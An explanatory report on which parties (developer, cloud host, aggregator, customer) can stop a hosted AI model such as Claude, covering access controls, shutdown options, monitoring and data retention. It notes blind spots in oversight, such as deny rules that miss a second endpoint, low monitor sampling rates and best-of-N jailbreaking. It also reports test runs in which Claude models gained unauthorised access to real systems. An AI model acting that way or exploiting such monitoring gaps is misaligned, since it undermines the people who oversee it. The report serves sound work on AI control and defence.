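# Who can stop an AI model served through a cloud platform or reseller

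## What stands between a model's developer and the people who use it?

Many organisations that rely on a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, buy it from a company that did not train it. A bank can get Anthropic's Claude models from Amazon or Google through the account it already uses for storage and databases. It keeps its existing logins, receives one invoice, and can often count the spending toward an amount it has already promised to spend with the cloud company. Other organisations are further removed from the developer because they use a product from a software firm that rents the model from an intermediary.

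In this report, the developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The host is the cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) that offers the model on its platform. The customer is the organisation that builds on the model or uses it in its work. EU law calls the customer a deployer when it uses an AI system under its own authority. An aggregator, or gateway, takes requests through one interface and passes them to several developers and hosts. A reseller is any company that sells access to a model it neither trained nor runs, with or without the developer's permission.

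Anyone who wants to stop a model has to act at one of these layers. Which layer works depends mostly on who runs the computation.

### Weights and inference

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and using the model doesn't change them. Running the model to answer a request is called inference. A computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, turns the request into numbers, and calculates the reply one fragment of text (a "token") at a time.

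Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking anyone. Most customers never receive the weights and can only call the model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request to an internet address, with a key or some other proof of identity, and another company's computers send back an answer. Customers can use the model this way only as long as that company keeps accepting their requests.

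Contracts make the same distinction. Microsoft's terms for image models from the developer Black Forest Labs leave ownership of the weights with the developer and give the customer only a "limited right to access and use" the models through Microsoft's service. But a company can run a model it does not own, so ownership does not show whose computers hold the weights.

### The arrangements in late 2026

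In the simplest case, the customer uses the developer's own API. Anthropic holds the weights, runs inference and bills customers who call Claude through its API, so those customers deal only with Anthropic.

In a host-operated service, the host runs inference on a copy of the weights inside its own systems. Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one example. AWS operates the Bedrock stack, sets the quotas and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a documentation page that compares Bedrock with a newer product. Google does the same for its equivalent service and also sets each model's retirement date, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. How well a host's access controls isolate its copy of the weights is a separate question from who operates the service.

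To the customer, a service operated by the developer can look almost identical to one operated by the cloud company. In the first case, the developer runs inference and the cloud company supplies the login, the billing or the computers. AWS opened one such service, Claude Platform on AWS, to all customers on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). The customer's software signs its request with AWS credentials or sends a key from the AWS console. AWS checks the identity, creates a short-lived token confirming it, and forwards the token to Anthropic. Anthropic runs the model, and AWS bills the customer for the usage. In October 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a similar Anthropic-managed option, which Google sells alongside the one it manages itself.

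A developer can operate a model service on a cloud company's machines, so the location of the machines does not settle who is in charge. When Claude Platform on AWS launched, Anthropic processed customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic also uses AWS infrastructure for inference. Claude on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS may therefore now run on the same kind of Amazon hardware, although AWS operates the first and Anthropic the second. Anthropic also operates a managed option on Google Cloud, where inference runs on Google's computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

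Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, Foundry, contains both types, and customers could easily miss the difference. OpenAI's models there are host-operated. Microsoft writes in its data-privacy documentation that it hosts them in its own Azure cloud, that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI.

Microsoft operates OpenAI's models in Foundry, but Anthropic operates Claude there under both of the settings that Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation also names Anthropic as seller and operator, even though in the first setting Azure machines handle everything from the incoming request to the computation on the chips. Only seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry can run on Azure. Anthropic's most capable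 models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. If OpenAI shut down its own API, its models in Foundry would keep running until Microsoft stopped them, whereas Anthropic could halt Claude in Foundry itself.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which type of arrangement a service uses. Google began a private preview of OpenAI models on 21 October 2026. The models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), neither company had published who operates the service day to day.

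An aggregator adds another layer between the developer and the user. One aggregator, LLM Gateway, offers Claude models through Google's Vertex AI (now called Agent Platform), according to its catalogue page *Vertex AI (Anthropic) Provider*. To do this, it needs an account with a company that has the model's weights and the chips to run it, but it needs neither itself. Some customers also run their own gateways. *Google Cloud adds Claude Apps Gateway for enterprises* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that a company installs between its programmers and Google Cloud to control sign-in, access rules, spending limits and the routing of requests. A company with such a gateway can use it to cut off its programmers' access to the model.

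The last arrangement is the closed environment, a network that the developer's staff cannot reach from outside, such as a classified government cloud. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, a separate set of data centres that US citizens operate and that can handle work covered by American arms-export rules. GovCloud is at most a partial example of a closed environment, because limiting who may run the machines does not by itself cut the developer off.

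In the table, the entry for weights follows from the entry for inference, because nobody can run a model without a copy of its weights. "Sells" refers to the company whose product the customer signs up for. The contract terms determine who the legal seller is.

| Arrangement | Holds the weights in use | Runs inference | Bills | Sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
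| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, through AWS Marketplace |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, on Google's computers | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic, through Google's marketplace |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure or its own infrastructure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic, through Azure Marketplace |
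| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Aggregator | The host or developer behind it | The host or developer behind it | Aggregator | Aggregator |
| Closed environment | The network's operator or a contractor | The network's operator or a contractor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer processes motor claims with an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out several steps by itself. The insurer's set-up is not unusual. It bought the agent from a software firm, which sends its requests through an aggregator to avoid a separate contract with every model developer. The aggregator routes those requests to Claude on Bedrock.

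A driver files a claim with photographs and a repair estimate. The agent bundles these into a request and sends it to the aggregator with the software firm's key. The aggregator checks the key, picks a route, and sends a new request to Bedrock under its own AWS account. AWS checks that account's credentials and quota, runs the model, and returns the answer through the aggregator to the agent. The agent then approves a payment, asks the driver for another document, or hands the file to a human.

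Five companies are involved: the insurer, the software firm, the aggregator, AWS and Anthropic. AWS receives a request from the aggregator, and the insurer's name may not appear in it. Anthropic trained the model but runs none of the machines involved. The insurer may not know that its claims go through Bedrock. On some days they may go elsewhere, because many such systems have a fallback, an automatic switch to another model or host when a request fails. Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one platform and fail over between them.

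### What "stopping" can mean

Suppose the agent starts approving fraudulent claims and somebody wants the model stopped. That could mean at least six different things.

The smallest way to stop a model is to refuse a single request. The agent gets no answer on one claim and moves on to the next. Even that request may not be stopped, because another model may answer it. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS said that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health would get a response from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at the older model's price.

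Revoking a key cuts off everyone who uses it. If the aggregator cancels the software firm's key, the claims agent stops working, and so does every other product in which the firm uses that key. Anyone with a second valid credential can get around the revocation. Some credentials also expire on their own. For example, a short-term key for Claude Platform on AWS lasts at most 12 hours.

Account suspension cuts off one customer, whatever keys it holds, and leaves the model available to other customers. Microsoft lists throttling (slowing an account down) and suspension among the possible consequences when it detects abuse. In a chain of companies, the effect depends on whose account is suspended. The software firm can suspend just the insurer. The aggregator can suspend the software firm, which also cuts off all the firm's clients. If AWS suspends the aggregator, every business that reaches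 Bedrock through that aggregator loses that route, including businesses with no connection to the insurer. AWS can't suspend only the insurer or the software firm because the aggregator is the only customer it can see.

Model withdrawal removes a model from a platform for all its customers. It happens routinely as models age, and the schedule differs between platforms. Anthropic applies its own API's retirement schedule to Foundry, while Google sets the dates for the Google-managed service. In late 2026, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 were still listed for Google's service, labeled "deprecated", but were not listed for Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. The insurer might not notice a withdrawal from Bedrock alone, because the aggregator's fallback could send the next claim to the same model on Google Cloud.

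Withdrawing a model everywhere cuts off access to it, provided that every operator acts. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn this way in June 2026, but by November Anthropic again listed it for Google's service, AWS and Foundry. The model could return because a withdrawal removes access but leaves the weights in storage.

Deleting the weights is the only stop on the list that nobody can undo by restoring access, but it works only if the developer and every host delete all their copies. In Foundry, a customer that has fine-tuned an OpenAI model (trained it further on its own data) can delete the fine-tuned version at any time, but Microsoft keeps running the original model for other customers.

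## What can each party technically switch off?

In this example, the insurer's claims agent runs on the software firm's servers, and the insurer has given the agent a login to its claims and payment systems. Each company between the agent and Claude's weights can refuse a request at the point it controls, but has to rely on someone else beyond that point.

### From the agent to the edge of Bedrock

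The insurer controls the login and can withdraw it without anyone's help. Without the login, the agent can't open a new claim or pay an old one, whichever model it uses. The software firm can shut the agent down, drop the insurer as a client, or delete the key it uses with the aggregator.

The aggregator uses a routing table, which matches each model name to one or more addresses. Portkey's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, for example, documents a gateway in which one entry sends requests to the Bedrock address for a chosen AWS region. If the aggregator deletes that entry, it stops using that route, but its table may hold another route to the same model.

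In the insurer's case, the aggregator calls Bedrock with its own AWS account. Some gateways use the customer's AWS account instead, such as the one described in TrueFoundry's *AWS Bedrock Mantle*. A software firm with that set-up would hold all the AWS controls described in the next few paragraphs, and could cut the gateway off from Bedrock by changing its own permissions.

### What the account holder can block

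AWS checks each call against rules that the account holder writes in IAM (Identity and Access Management), AWS's permissions system. For the insurer's claims, the account holder is the aggregator.

A customer can't shut off a model on Bedrock just by cancelling the subscription to it. Bedrock makes its models available by default and starts a subscription automatically the first time an account calls one, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. If the customer deletes the agreement, the next call creates it again. Removing staff's permission to subscribe doesn't block the first call either, and calls may go through for up to 15 minutes while Bedrock finishes setting up the subscription. Some developers' models, including OpenAI's and Meta's, aren't sold through AWS Marketplace, so a customer can't use a rule about Marketplace subscriptions to block them specifically.

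A rule that denies use of the model itself does work. The account holder names the model and denies every Bedrock action on it in all regions. A company with many AWS accounts can impose the rule on all of them centrally with a service control policy. AWS's *Manage model subscriptions with License Manager* explains that such a company can also subscribe to a model once and share access with its other accounts. This lets the company decide in one place which accounts get the model, but it still needs the deny rule to block the model.

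Even a deny rule can leave a gap, because Bedrock has two endpoints (addresses that accept requests), each with its own permissions. AWS's example rule for blocking a Claude model covers actions whose names begin with "bedrock:". The newer endpoint's actions begin with "bedrock-mantle:", which IAM treats as a separate service, so an aggregator that copied only the example could leave that endpoint open. To block requests there, the aggregator has to deny permission to create an inference request, either for one model or for all of them. It can also deny the use of API keys on that endpoint, which stops every program that relies on a key but not programs that sign their requests with AWS credentials.

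These rules cover only the models that AWS serves through its managed services. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* warns that its organisation-wide blocks don't apply to DeepSeek models that a customer has imported or runs directly on rented machines. Anyone can do this with DeepSeek's models because their weights are published, but Claude's customers have no copy of the model to run themselves.

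### What AWS can close at the front door

AWS runs the endpoints and can refuse any request sent to them. It can reject an account's credentials, stop serving a model to everybody, or change quotas. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, the older endpoint gives each account a fixed number of requests and tokens per minute for each model, while the newer one queues requests and shares out capacity. A host could severely slow an agent by cutting its account's quota to almost nothing, without formally suspending the account.

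AWS can also block a single model for a single account. When a writer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried Claude Fable 5 on the newer endpoint, Bedrock reported the model as "unavailable". Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* attributes this to the account's data retention setting. The model accepted only a setting named for sharing data with the provider, and the account hadn't chosen it. AWS built that check for another purpose, but it shows that Bedrock can already block one model while the rest of the account keeps running.

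To withdraw a model from all of Bedrock, AWS has to remove it from both endpoints in every region that serves it. Each region has its own version of both endpoints, and the older one can pass a request to another region if the customer has asked for that.

### Inside Bedrock, where the weights are

An AWS account is an isolated set of machines, storage and permissions. Nobody in one account can access anything in another without its owner's permission. In Bedrock, AWS uses separate accounts to isolate the companies that supply models from the machines that run them.

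A developer uploads its model to what AWS calls an escrow account. Bedrock's inference account can call the models in the escrow account, but the escrow account has no permission to reach Bedrock's accounts, according to AWS documentation quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. Developers also have no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

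When a request reaches Amazon Bedrock, the endpoint checks permissions, logs the call, and passes the request to a runtime, the software that manages inference. The runtime gets the model from a separate AWS account that stores the base weights, according to AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024). The Bedrock service team owns the account in which the model runs. Some of the computing capacity is open to all customers and some is reserved for a single large customer, so withdrawing a model means removing it from both.

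AWS keeps one such deployment account for each developer. AWS re:Post's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that model providers can't access these accounts. In effect, Anthropic can put a model into Bedrock, but AWS decides what happens to it afterwards.

AWS has since blocked its own staff from accessing the machines too. Both endpoints now run on an inference engine named Mantle. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that AWS left out the usual tools for logging in to a server remotely, so no operator can sign in to the machines or read a prompt. New inference software needs a valid signature before it can run. The machines that handle weights also use a security chip to produce cryptographic evidence of what software they are running. AWS now allows some exceptions to zero operator access for particular models, according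 to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The design keeps people away from customers' data, but AWS can still stop a model because it administers the service through automated tools. An engineer can't log in to the server that is handling the insurer's claim, but AWS can take that server out of service or stop sending it work.

Anthropic has no comparable tool on Bedrock. It can't log in to the deployment account, and it can't install an update that refuses requests, because it doesn't control what software Bedrock accepts. It can't suspend the aggregator either. Anthropic notes that customers don't need an Anthropic account to use Claude on Bedrock, so there may be no account for it to close.

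Anthropic can't hide a remote switch in a model's weights, because weights are only numbers and can't contact Anthropic to check whether they still have permission to run. Anthropic could train a model to refuse certain requests, but it would have to do that before delivery, so the training couldn't take into account problems discovered later.

Deleting the original upload is another option, but not a reliable emergency stop. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether Bedrock goes back to the escrow account after it has put a model into service. If it does, deleting the upload might stop new machines from loading the model. Machines that had already loaded it would keep running it, and Anthropic couldn't reach any copy in the deployment account.

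On Bedrock, the developer has to ask AWS, the host, to stop a model. If AWS agrees, it can stop the model completely, because it controls both the endpoints and the machines behind them. Until AWS acts, Claude keeps running on Bedrock, even if Anthropic has already shut down its own API.

### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Anthropic would also have to ask Google to stop Claude on the service that Google manages. Customers there send requests to Google's own endpoints and run no machines themselves. A customer can stop an agent by removing the role that lets it request predictions. Google can stop the model for everyone, but like AWS it would have to do so at several endpoints. Anthropic lists a global endpoint, which sends requests to any region with spare capacity, as well as endpoints for the United States, the EU and single regions. OpenAI would likewise have to ask Microsoft to stop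 the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in Foundry.

The services that Anthropic operates itself work differently. A company that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS gets a new Anthropic organisation, tied to its AWS account, and tells Anthropic its name, country and intended use. Anthropic sets the organisation's rate limits and monthly spending cap. Because Anthropic runs the model, it can close that organisation or withdraw a model from the whole service without asking AWS.

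AWS can still stop the same service by refusing to issue the identity token that each request to Anthropic needs. The customer also has some control over the token. Anthropic says the token feature is off in every AWS account until the customer enables it, and that a program needs two permissions to use it. If either permission is removed, the program's requests fail.

Spending limits are a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency. Anthropic's spending figures can lag about two hours behind actual use, so an agent can run well past the limit, at the customer's expense, before the limit stops it. The limit then resets at midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, and the agent can start again unless somebody has dealt with it by then.

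Microsoft and Anthropic share control of Claude in Foundry in a similar way. According to Microsoft documentation, Anthropic runs the model, while Microsoft manages identity, billing and the API that customers call. A Microsoft Learn answer that predates the Azure option cites this documentation. Microsoft can therefore block a customer's requests before they reach Anthropic. The customer can cut off its own access by revoking a role, changing a key or deleting its deployment (the named copy of the service that its software calls).

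If the customer chose the Azure-hosted option, Microsoft could shut down the servers or cut off the network. Under the Anthropic-hosted option, it can block access through its own platform but has no servers to shut down.

The Claude service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud resembles the Azure-hosted option, so Google could withdraw the computers, the login or the billing.

A developer-operated service therefore depends on two companies, and either can stop it. Anthropic can remove one faulty model and leave the rest of the service running, but if the cloud company takes back its machines, every model on them stops. Neither action affects the host-operated version. Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock use separate pools of capacity, and if Anthropic closes the first, Bedrock keeps running.

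### What a stop does to an agent at work

An agent is more awkward to cut off than a chatbot because it may be halfway through a job, while a chatbot's user is only left without an answer.

An agent works in a loop. The software firm's program sends Claude the claim and a list of tools, such as "look up policy" or "approve payment". Claude can't act in the insurer's systems itself in this set-up, so it replies with text that names a tool and the details to give it. The program carries out the action and sends the result back to Claude with the next request. This repeats until the claim is finished or the program hands it to a human. AWS calls this client-side tool use in its documentation, and both Bedrock endpoints support it.

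Parties can also intervene as the model's answer returns. On the older endpoint, the account holder can set up Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that checks both the prompt and the model's answer. The aggregator can drop the answer. The software firm's program can refuse payments above a set amount or require a person to confirm them. The program's check is the last of these before the payment, and it keeps working if the model changes.

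Suppose the program, on Claude's instruction, tells the payment system to send a driver $4,000, and AWS withdraws the model a minute later. When the program then asks Claude for a note to put on the file, the request fails. The driver still gets the money, but without the note the claim looks open, and someone who picks it up might pay it again.

The withdrawal stops the agent from getting further answers from the model, but it doesn't reverse the payment or any others the agent approved that day. If the agent scheduled a transfer for Friday, it will still go out, because the insurer's payment system already has the instruction and doesn't need Claude to carry it out. If the program keeps retrying every few seconds, the agent will resume when the model comes back, perhaps on a claim that a human has since settled.

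Withdrawing Claude may not stop the agent if the program can fall back to another model. Google's managed service and Foundry don't support Anthropic's setting for switching models on the server, and Anthropic tells customers of both to put the fallback in their own code, so whoever wrote the program decides whether the agent switches. AWS or Anthropic could withdraw Claude and have no way to prevent another company's model from handling the next claim with the same tools and login. The insurer may want this if the fault was in Claude, but if somebody has been tricking the agent with forged repair estimates, the replacement may accept them too.

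Some loops run outside the customer's software. Bedrock can run some tools itself on its newer endpoint, including web search, and can work on a long request in the background, even if the software firm's own system crashes. AWS has a separate permission for cancelling a request in progress, so an account holder that wants to stop quickly needs someone who has it. Google also sells a service for running agents, which keeps a record of past sessions. An agent running there depends on Google for the loop as well as for access to the model.

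In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic manages the agent's sessions and schedules as well as the model. When customers use the service through Claude Platform on AWS, an agent can work for up to six hours without a message from a user. The session then pauses until someone sends a message, which renews its authentication. Anthropic's own API has no such limit. Revoking a key may not end a session already under way, so the customer should also stop the session directly and then check for scheduled runs.

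Anthropic is much better placed to halt these agents than to halt the insurer's agent, because it runs more of what they need. But customers can run the agents' commands on their own machines, and Anthropic can't undo what an agent has already done there.

The insurer's best emergency switch is therefore its own login. Switching it off stops the agent under any model, including a fallback, even when the insurer doesn't know who hosts Claude. The insurer then has to review the unfinished claims and cancel any pending payments, because no company further up the chain can do this for it.

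The table shows what each party can do. "By asking" means that the party deals directly with a company that has the control, though the company may decline to use it. "Cannot" means that the party has neither the control nor direct dealings with whoever does. The first five rows follow the insurer's claims through Bedrock. In the last two, the aggregator uses Claude Platform on AWS instead.

| Party | Stop only the insurer's agent | Suspend the aggregator's account on the platform | Withdraw the model from the platform | Stop a fallback to another model |
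|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Alone | Cannot | Cannot | By asking the software firm |
| Software firm | Alone | Cannot | Cannot | Alone in its own code; by asking the aggregator for other routes |
| Aggregator | By asking the software firm | Alone, by closing its own account | By asking AWS | Alone for its own routes |
| AWS, on Bedrock | Cannot | Alone | Alone | Only if the fallback also runs on Bedrock |
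| Anthropic, on Bedrock | Cannot | By asking AWS | By asking AWS | Only if the fallback runs on a service Anthropic operates |
| Anthropic, on Claude Platform on AWS | Cannot | Alone | Alone | Only if the fallback runs on a service Anthropic operates |
| AWS, on Claude Platform on AWS | Cannot | Alone | By asking Anthropic, or alone by closing the whole service | Only if the fallback needs AWS |

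## Who would notice that a hosted model needs stopping?

Somebody has to notice a problem before using any of these switches, and noticing can take much longer than the stop itself. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key for Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its own models.

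### What each company sees on Bedrock

The insurer has the best evidence that its agent is going wrong, because it knows which claims were genuine and where the money went. But it sees only its own claims. If they keep logs, the software firm can compare the agent's behaviour across all its clients, and the aggregator can compare traffic from all the firms that use it. AWS advises customers to build in monitoring and guardrails early in development.

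A customer that watches its Bedrock account can still miss a change to the account's data settings. Bedrock has two endpoints, and the newer one writes to AWS's audit log under a different name, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. Alarms set for the old name won't go off if somebody changes the settings through the new endpoint.

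AWS handles requests from every account but relies mostly on software to monitor them. Its automated abuse detection may check for violations of AWS's rules or the model developer's. If it finds a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder for an explanation, and may suspend the account if the holder doesn't reply. In the insurer's case, the email would go to the aggregator, which may not know what the request was for.

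Anthropic sees the least of what customers do with a hosted model. It can't read prompts or answers on Bedrock, and its *Service Specific Terms* state the same for Google's managed service. Its most capable models are an exception on both platforms. Anthropic presumably learns how much customers use its models, since it earns money from that use, but token counts don't show whether somebody was writing emails or malware.

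Child-safety checks are also split between the model's developer and the cloud platform. Anthropic says it uses classifiers and a database of known images to find child sexual abuse material on its "first-party services". AWS looks for such images on Bedrock, and may block the request and report it to the authorities.

### Why Anthropic wanted to see more

Anthropic changed its rules on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. It labelled both "Covered Models", its term for models that it considers a substantial step up in capability and riskier if misused. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

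By default, all prompts to and answers from a Covered Model must be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers it. Under Anthropic's terms, this rule overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention, which means that nobody stores a customer's prompts or answers after the model has replied. The earlier retention rules still apply to older models.

Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some attacks show up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that judges each prompt separately can block nearly all of them and miss the one that works, but anyone looking at the stored traffic would see hundreds of attempts from the same source.

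Stolen keys raise a similar problem, because a thief who uses a company's key to attack that company may send requests that each look ordinary. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen such attacks on real customers and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

### Who reads Fable's traffic

At first, Anthropic wanted to read the prompts and answers itself. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed "provider_data_share" as the only permitted setting for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under this setting, Anthropic received the prompts and answers and kept them for up to 30 days, and AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic could now detect misuse on Bedrock, but it still had to ask AWS to suspend an account.

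AWS has since taken over the review. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* lists the setting for Fable as "aws_review". AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, scans it automatically, and may have its own staff read what the scan flags. It doesn't share the content with Anthropic, even for accounts that still have the June setting.

This gives AWS both detection and the power to suspend, so it can act on what it finds without asking anyone. But Anthropic knows the model better and sees attacks on its own services that AWS can't see. If an attacker splits the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's API, each company has only part of the evidence. AWS's documentation on retention and abuse detection doesn't describe any way for AWS reviewers to pass findings to Anthropic. Customers have agreed in Anthropic's terms that Anthropic may review their Covered Model traffic, but Bedrock doesn't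 currently support that review.

The account holder chooses the setting, so if the insurer's claims went to Fable, the aggregator would consent to the review for every business it serves, and the insurer might never hear about it.

The rule also excludes most models. AWS retains nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the account's settings. When Fable declines a suspicious request and Opus 4.8 answers it, AWS keeps the request to Fable but not the answer from Opus. Some misuse may not need the most capable model. For example, a threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

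### Leaving the data with the customer

Anthropic announced a third arrangement at about the time it released Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can store its traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated tools search a rolling window of that traffic for signs of a stolen key or of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

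Warning the customer's security team should work well when someone steals a key. The team can recognise requests that the customer's own people didn't send, and can revoke the key without asking anyone. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, or if a dishonest employee is on the team that receives the warnings. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, which reduces that risk. The announcement doesn't mention sending the warnings to Anthropic or the host as well.

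OpenAI has previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, that would give the developer slightly more information. It would scan a customer's stored traffic and send OpenAI a label for the type of activity, but not the content, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The label could be enough for OpenAI to start asking questions.

Anthropic planned to introduce its safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, which on Bedrock lasts through 31 December 2026. Filters still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. But until the safeguards are running, only a customer that has kept its own logs can look for an attack on its account spread over several days.

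### The hosts' own rules and exemptions

Each host has its own monitoring rules, which vary by model and contract. The table is based on documentation from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A "master agreement" is a contract that some customers have with Google instead of its standard online terms.

| Model and host | What the host keeps or checks for abuse | Whose staff may read it | Exemptions |
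|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks | Eligible customers can request zero retention |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| Most of Google's own models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google's | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
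| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google's, if flagged | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Google's, if flagged | Projects for which the developer approves zero retention |
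| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Checks prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse | Microsoft's | "Managed" customers may apply to modify the monitoring |

Google's exemption for master agreements probably covers some of its largest customers, so it may have the least insight into some of its heaviest users. For the models in the fifth row, which Google calls "Advanced AI", a master agreement alone doesn't exempt a customer. Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project, which lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account and review them. A reseller must include equivalent duties in its contracts with many of its own customers and give Google the right to enforce them.

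Google and the developers both run automated tools on this traffic, so Anthropic can see more there than on Bedrock. Google's documentation says customers must let Google share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data where Google stores it.

Claude in Foundry needs no such arrangement between companies, because Anthropic runs inference there and can look for misuse and act on it itself. According to Microsoft, Anthropic is also the data processor, the company legally responsible for handling the data on the customer's behalf. A customer with zero retention must open a separate Azure subscription before it can use a Covered Model under the standard rule. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the retained data as it does for its own API.

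### Privacy against detection

Many companies chose Bedrock because the model's developer never saw their data. When Anthropic began requiring access to that data in June, the companies' lawyers had to treat Anthropic as another company handling it, which meant new contracts and a new entry in their privacy records. US law requires hospitals to have an agreement with any company that handles patients' records for them, and InfoQ reported that many had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. One German user called Anthropic's requirement a "deal breaker". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up its role as a neutral party between customers and developers.

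Even Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day data retention rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic's policy at launch allowed it to keep flagged material longer, for up to two years.

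Stored data is also exposed to theft and court orders. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the judge made the company keep users' chats that were due for deletion. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had no data of theirs to keep.

Anthropic's case for retention is strong against an attacker who spreads harmless-looking requests over several days, because nobody can connect those requests without stored traffic. Retention may also help the customer if the attacker is using its stolen key. But a strict rule can defeat its own purpose, because customers that refuse it can stay on Opus 4.8, where nobody retains anything, or move to a competitor. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors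 didn't adopt it. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Keeping the data in the customer's own account answers most objections about who holds and reads it, but Anthropic's software still has to decrypt the traffic to scan it. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, so customers had to trust what the developers said the software would do.

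### When the model is at fault

Most monitoring of hosted models looks for customers who break the usage rules, so it can miss a fault in the model that harms customers who are using it properly. Suppose an insurer uses Claude to check car repair estimates, and Claude starts accepting any estimate laid out in a certain way. The drivers' claims wouldn't trigger an abuse filter, and the insurer would see only a few payments that look slightly high.

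Rare faults are especially hard to find in one customer's traffic. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. If a fault in the claims agent were equally rare, an insurer with 200 claims a day would see it about once every eight months and would probably put it down to chance.

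Anthropic had the records of those tests but missed the incidents at first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company noticed them only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's continuous monitoring also checks only 0.2% of some types of internal traffic. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at that rate.

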